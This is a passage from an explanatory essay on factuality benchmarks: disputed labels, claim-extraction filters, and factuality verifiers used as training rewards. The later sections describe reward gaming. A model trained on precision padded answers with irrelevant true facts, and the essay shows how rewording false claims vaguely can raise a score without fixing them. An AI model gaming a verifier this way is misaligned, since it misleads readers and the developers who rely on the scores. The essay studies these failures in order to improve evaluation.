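Some of the disputed labels are plainly wrong. SciFact labels the claim "*CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The study cited for this label found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease. But among carriers of one rare mutation, the odds of breast cancer were 2.26 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 5.15. This result doesn't rule out a large effect, so the study's lack of convincing evidence for an association is not evidence that there is none.

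Other disputes can't be resolved this way. One is over the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. Factcheck-Bench, another older dataset, labels it false, while DeepFact-Eval labeled it true and cited the medal counts. Neither label has to rest on a factual mistake, because people can accept the same counts and still disagree about the word "remarkable", as the fact-checkers did over "most states".

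One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask many more people, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They showed people pairs of sentences and asked them to mark on a sliding scale how likely the second was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable participants, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement is only noise, the ratings should form a single bell curve around the right answer. If people read the sentences in two ways, there should be two clusters, and new participants should fall into the same two. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture,

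p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

where each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread σ, and w is the share of ratings that belong to it. They then checked which model better predicted the ratings they had set aside.

Most pairs had a single cluster, but 20% had a second one with a weight above 0.2. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. Averaging would hide such disagreement, because if half the participants are sure that a sentence follows and the other half think the evidence leaves it open, the average falls at a point on the scale that nobody chose.

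In a separate experiment, annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge, but it still casts doubt on the assumption that annotators will agree if they see the whole document.

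Sometimes, however, a missing detail does cause the disagreement. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned nearly 11,000 search-engine questions into claims and had annotators check them against sections of Wikipedia articles. This dataset later became AmbiFC. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, so both labels are correct for their own sections. Adding the country to the claim would resolve this disagreement, unlike the one over what counts as "remarkable", which no extra detail about medals would settle.

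Agreement among the annotators was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.36. Thorne and colleagues then chose a single label for each item using a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is. This method corrects careless mistakes well, but it would also discard a reasonable minority reading.

### How faulty labels change rankings

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind NegHalu, measured how much such labels matter. They had four large models judge 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. When a model disagreed with the label and three AI judges approved its reasoning, two people examined the example. If neither person saw anything debatable, the researchers changed the label when both found the reasoning correct, and counted the disagreement as the model's error when both found it incorrect. They classed the rest as ambiguous.

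People examined 344 examples and found that 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of the whole collection), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and 68 were model errors. The counts before and after cleaning imply that most corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", so the old labels were more often too strict than too lenient.

In 38% of the ambiguous examples, the largest group, the document left something out or referred to it indirectly. Another 30% had vague wording or more than one meaning. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. In 10%, it depended on rounding, as when the figure is 1,000.3 in the document and 1,000 in the statement.

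Nine verifiers took part in the comparison. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100, with ranks in brackets, for three of them.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 (1st) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 (6th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 (3rd) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, looked slightly better than o1 before the cleaning and clearly worse afterwards. Problems in a sixth of the examples could have led a developer to choose the wrong model.

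Seo and colleagues suggest that scores on the ambiguous examples are low because datasets treat ambiguity differently, but this cannot fully explain o1's score of 9.4. Random guessing would score about 50, so o1 must have contradicted the labels almost every time. The selection method probably also lowered the scores. An example could enter the ambiguous set only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its label, and o1 is likely to disagree with the same labels. Removing these examples then raises o1's score more than MiniCheck's.

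Seo and colleagues excluded the four models from the ranking to avoid bias, but two of the four come from OpenAI, which also made o1. They also did not check any label that all four models accepted. Part of MiniCheck's fall may therefore reflect how the researchers looked for errors, just as auditing only disputes could bias the DeepFact labels. The labels they found to be wrong are still wrong, as are those that researchers found among Gemini's apparent errors on ConflictBench.

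### When labels and verifiers use different evidence

*Peerify*, by Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), presents a benchmark of 800 claims from peer reviews of machine learning papers. A verifier has to decide whether the reviewed paper supports each claim fully, partly or not at all, or leaves it undetermined. Automated labels matched human labels on 90.3% of 300 claims, yet no verifier had an accuracy above 38% on the same claims.

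GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately assigned each claim an "automated" label, and a person settled the 40% of cases on which they disagreed. The labellers read the authors' replies to the reviewers, while the verifiers read only the paper. Suppose a reviewer calls a method slow, the authors concede the point, and the paper gives no running times. The label based on the reply would be "supported", but a careful verifier would answer "undetermined".

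Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also labeled all 800 claims a second time, based on the papers. The two sets of labels agree on only 21.9% of claims. Chance alone would produce 20.4% agreement, given how often each set uses each label, so kappa is about 0.02. A verifier that perfectly reproduced the paper-based labels would score only 21.9% against the reply-based ones. The best score on the 300 claims, 37.7%, is barely higher than the 35.7% from always answering "partially supported". These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the verifiers read the papers.

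The best verifier, o4-mini, scored 51% on the paper-based labels, compared with 45% for always answering "undetermined". Reviewers' statements are often open to interpretation, so it is unclear how much higher a perfect reader would score.

The results are easier to interpret for another 500 claims, because the researchers extracted them from the papers themselves and the right answer was always "supported". With its best search method, o4-mini passed 90% of these claims, and when given the exact supporting paragraph, it passed 99%. The researchers inspected 150 errors by five verifiers. In 55%, the verifier had found the right passage but did not rate the claim fully supported because the passage lacked some detail in the claim, such as an exact count. In 36%, the search had missed the passage, and in 9% the verifier's output was unreadable. This part of the benchmark can reveal only over-rejection,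 because it contains no false claims.

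## Vague claims left unchecked, and verifiers used as training rewards

Expert labels and AI verdicts cover only the claims that reach the verifier. The filter that keeps opinions out of a factuality score can also remove vague or hedged statements about the world. If a removed statement is false, it can't lower the score.

Filtering also affects tests of verifiers. Before Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in their 14 datasets, they had a language model read each statement without its document and discard those that seemed ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. The step removed about 42% of the examples, so the resulting scores are weak evidence of how verifiers handle the kinds of statement it discarded.

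### Three definitions of a checkable claim

VeriScore's extractor skips advice, fiction and opinions, but its definition of a verifiable claim, as a single event or state, does not mention vague words. When it extracts a very general claim, a search often can't settle it and VeriScore counts it as unsupported, so vagueness can lower a score as well as protect it. Song and colleagues give the example that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing world, which no single search result is likely to confirm.

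Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a more elaborate system called Claimify. It processes each sentence in three steps:

1. Selection: a model decides whether the sentence contains anything specific and verifiable, and cuts the rest.
2. Disambiguation: the model looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. If the context doesn't show which reading is right, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear part. This removed 2.4–5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.
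3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone.

Claimify's instructions do not treat vagueness as ambiguity, so a claim can keep a phrase like "some experts". The selection step removes speculation. It dropped a sentence saying that regenerative medicine "could revolutionize" transplantation, and it cut a prediction that some threatened organisms "may not survive much longer" but kept the statement that human activities threaten them. The instructions also exclude sentences about a lack of information. If a report says that its sources contain no data on children, Claimify would leave that unchecked, even if one of the sources has such data.

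The third definition comes from FactBench, a set of difficult questions for testing factual accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reuses FactBench's prompt to train models. The prompt requires a claim to be specific, objective and factual, and to avoid vague terms, but its worked examples are more lenient. One accepts the claim that gold "could be more viable" in consumer electronics if its price drops, because the claim states a condition and implies a measurable tendency.

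These definitions can give opposite results for the same sentence. "Several countries have banned the drug" would probably pass Claimify's filter but might fail FactBench's. "The drug could become cheaper if its patent expired" would probably fail Claimify's and pass FactBench's.

### Measuring what extraction loses

Metropolitansky and Larson divide each sentence into elements to measure how much checkable information an extractor misses. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements: the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes. The last two are verifiable. An extractor that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" has found a claim in the sentence but omitted both numbers.

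They applied this measure to answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o running every extractor.

| Extractor | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore rarely extracts opinions, but it misses 44% of the checkable information. A model could get a high precision score even if nearly half of the checkable information in its text went unexamined.

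GPT-4o also identified the elements and judged whether the claims covered them. The researchers reviewed 80 sentences and agreed with 97% of its coverage judgments. A bigger limitation is that the measure counts the omission of an unverifiable element as a success, so a filter scores higher when it drops a misleading sentence containing "could". The measure shows how well an extractor separates verifiable from unverifiable content, but it doesn't show how much misleading content escapes checking.

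Extraction can also lose context. Suppose a podcast guest, John Smith, supports government regulation of electric vehicles, and the extractor returns only "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and reject the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included all the missing context. With Google Search, the two verdicts differed for about 12% of claims from both Claimify and VeriScore.

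When the verdicts on the shorter and full versions of a claim differed, the shorter version was more often the one that passed. Only the shorter version passed for 6.5% of Claimify's claims and 7.4% of VeriScore's, while only the full version passed for 5.0% and 4.5%, respectively. A claim with less detail is easier to support, so some bias towards over-acceptance is expected. With the same evidence, the full version should never pass alone, because it entails the shorter one. Those cases probably occurred because the verifier searched separately for each version.

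### How rewording can raise a score

Suppose a report on a drug contains 20 precise claims, and the evidence supports 18. The two false claims are "Twelve countries have withdrawn the drug" (none has) and "The drug doubles the risk of stroke" (it has no effect on strokes). The report scores 18/20, or 0.90. The writer then changes the false claims to "Several countries have withdrawn the drug" and "The drug may increase the risk of stroke". The new score depends on how the filter treats these two vaguer claims.

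| What happens to the reworded claims | Supported ÷ checked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The filter drops both | 18/18 | 1.00 |
| The filter drops "may", and the verifier rejects "several" | 18/19 | 0.95 |
| The verifier rejects both | 18/20 | 0.90 |

Claimify's rules point to the second row. In the first row, the report gets a perfect score, but a reader may still conclude that regulators have withdrawn the drug and that it causes strokes.

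Adding recall does not solve this. If the target is 20 supported claims, recall stays at 18/20 when the filter drops both claims, and the combined score still rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

Changing "twelve" to "several" can also be an honest correction, as it would be if four countries had withdrawn the drug. Checking the new sentence could show whether the change was a correction, but if a filter drops the sentence, the score is the same either way.

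Developers could at least report how many statements the filter removed, as in "18 of 18 claims supported, 2 statements unchecked". Validation studies also leave these statements unchecked. The people who checked OpenAI's production grader judged only the claims it had extracted, so their agreement with it doesn't show whether it left out false statements.

### A verifier as the reward

When a verifier's verdicts are used as the training reward, a model may learn to exploit a gap that its developers never noticed, even if nobody deliberately rewords claims.

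Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore's verdicts and found that rewarding factual precision had several side effects. A model can raise its precision by writing less, or by writing true things that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

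The researchers therefore combined three rewards:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Including W discourages irrelevant answers. λ sets the weight on detail, and μ sets the weight on relevance. The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

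| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

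The second model from the top did not write less, although the researchers had warned about shorter answers. This may be partly because the "+ 1" in their formula gives an answer with one correct claim a score of only 1/2, while an answer with 50 correct claims scores 50/51. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers, detail fell by about a quarter.

The model trained with an added reward for detail had the best precision in the table and the worst win rate, so anyone who looked only at VeriScore's results would have chosen it. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance reward fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by a few points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly adds a reward for answers that people tend to prefer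 and a penalty for excessive length.

None of these figures comes from human judges. The final tests used the original VeriScore with different underlying models from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned the quirks of one judge. But the training version and the original both extract claims before checking them and rely on Google Search, so a model that learned to exploit either step could raise its score on both.

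The formula also rewards the rewording in the drug report. With 18 of 20 claims supported, the precision term is 18/21, or 0.86. If the filter drops the two reworded claims, the term rises to 18/19, or 0.95. That gain of 0.09 is almost as large as the 0.1 bonus for writing a better answer than the original model. Deleting the false claims would produce the same gain, so the verifier's part of the reward does not favor deleting them over making them vague.

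### Which errors survive training

A similar problem arises when the filter keeps a claim but the verifier tends to pass it wrongly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, 180 are false and precise, and 20 are false and of a kind the verifier judges badly. The verifier passes 90% of the true claims, 10% of the precise false ones and 50% of the other false ones. In each round of training, the model learns to write each kind of claim in proportion to its share of the claims that passed.

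| Rounds of training | False claims, as a share of all claims | Hard-to-judge claims, as a share of false ones | Share of false claims the verifier catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 86% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 74% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 93% | 53% |

In this example, training nearly eliminates false claims. But the verifier misjudges most of those that remain, so it catches a smaller share of false claims than before, even though it has not changed. Its validation results from before training would greatly overstate its current reliability. Real training is less abrupt, but it also favors false claims that the verifier misjudges.

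When a verifier is used as a training reward, its bias affects what the model learns to write. A verifier that accepts smoothed conclusions, which are stronger than their sources justify, would encourage the model to write more of them. If the verifier instead rejects negated statements regardless of the evidence, as small models did on NegHalu, it would discourage the model from writing "The drug does not cause strokes" even when that is true.

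Chen and colleagues observed the general effect when their model drifted towards irrelevant facts under a reward that did not measure relevance. They did not measure drift towards vague, smoothed or otherwise misjudged claims, which is an inference from how such rewards work. Researchers could look for this drift by comparing how many sentences the filter removes before and after training, and by having people check a sample of the removed sentences.

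### A model trained to prefer "several"

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, comes closer to a direct example. A model lists its claims, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and writes its answer using only the claims it is confident about. To produce the first training examples, the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B a sample answer about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago. Police had fired on strikers the day before the riot. In the sample answer, "two demonstrators were killed" has a confidence of 0.4 because sources disagree about the number, while "several" has a confidence of 0.95, so only "several" appears in the final text.

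The reward used later in training also favors "several" over "two". Each claim earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if VeriScore's verifier finds it correct and loses 0.6 if not. At the stated confidence levels, the expected reward is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 for "two" and 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for "several".

FactBench's prompt discourages vague claims by giving the whole answer a reward of −1 if fewer than 70% of its claims count as verifiable. But nearly a third of the claims can still be too vague without triggering the penalty. Unlike the dropped claims in the drug report, these vague claims still go to the verifier and earn a reward if they pass.

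CURE was 65.9% accurate on biographies, compared with 47.1% for Chen and colleagues' method, and 84.4% accurate on FactBench, compared with 77.1%. Liu and Wang also measured recall and the quality of the confidence estimates, but not how specific the claims were. Some of the gain could come from safer wording and some from the model judging better what it knows, but their results can't separate the two.

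They observed another side effect when they rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence at the same time, which was that about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Most of its claims were correct by then, so giving every claim high confidence was usually rewarded. Training the two skills in separate stages worked better.

### When vague wording is accurate

A writer can be right to choose "several" over a disputed number. A writer who doesn't know how many people died should not invent a figure, and "may" is the accurate word when the evidence is weak. A verifier that treated every vague claim as false would encourage models to guess.

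A vague claim can still be false, though. If police killed exactly two demonstrators, many readers would call "several" wrong, because the word usually suggests more than two.

One solution to vague claims is to ask for a number with an honest range. Another is to reward claims for how informative they are. In information theory, a claim that leaves n of 100 equally likely possibilities carries log₂(100/n) bits of information. A verifier could award that many points if the claim is correct and none if it is wrong.

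Suppose a model has written 18 supported claims and is about to add a claim about how many people a riot injured. Any number from 1 to 100 seemed equally likely beforehand. The model now assigns a 90% probability to the number being between 30 and 50, and a 15% probability to it being exactly 40. The table compares Chen and colleagues' precision reward with the expected number of bits, taking "several" to mean at least three.

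| Claim | Chance of being right | Precision reward if the filter drops vague claims | Precision reward if vague claims count as false | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people were injured. | 99% | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.03 |
| Exactly 40 people were injured. | 15% | 0.908 | 0.908 | 1.00 |
| Between 30 and 50 people were injured. | 90% | 0.945 | 0.945 | 2.03 |

"Several" gets the highest precision reward if the filter drops vague claims, but it scores lower than a guess that is probably wrong if vague claims count as false. The range does well in every column and has by far the highest expected information, so a reward based on information would favor the range, which is the most useful of the three answers.

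It is hard to decide what seemed likely beforehand, because a claim like "The reform was a remarkable success" has no obvious scale, unlike a count of injuries. A language model could estimate how surprising such a claim would be, but it might do so badly. Rewarding information also encourages precise trivia, such as the number of windows in a hospital, so developers would still need to reward relevance.

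A probability is the equivalent of a range for words like "may" and "likely". CURE prints its confidence next to each claim, which is more definite than a hedge. A developer can check whether about 70% of the claims with a confidence of 0.7 are correct, though a single outcome can't show whether that score was right. The scores are only moderately informative so far. On FactBench, a correct claim scored higher than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

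When sources disagree, a writer can also report the disagreement, which a verifier can check against the sources. The Haymarket example gives common estimates of 1,500 to 3,000 people for the size of the crowd. It could also have given the differing estimates for the number of deaths, instead of "several".
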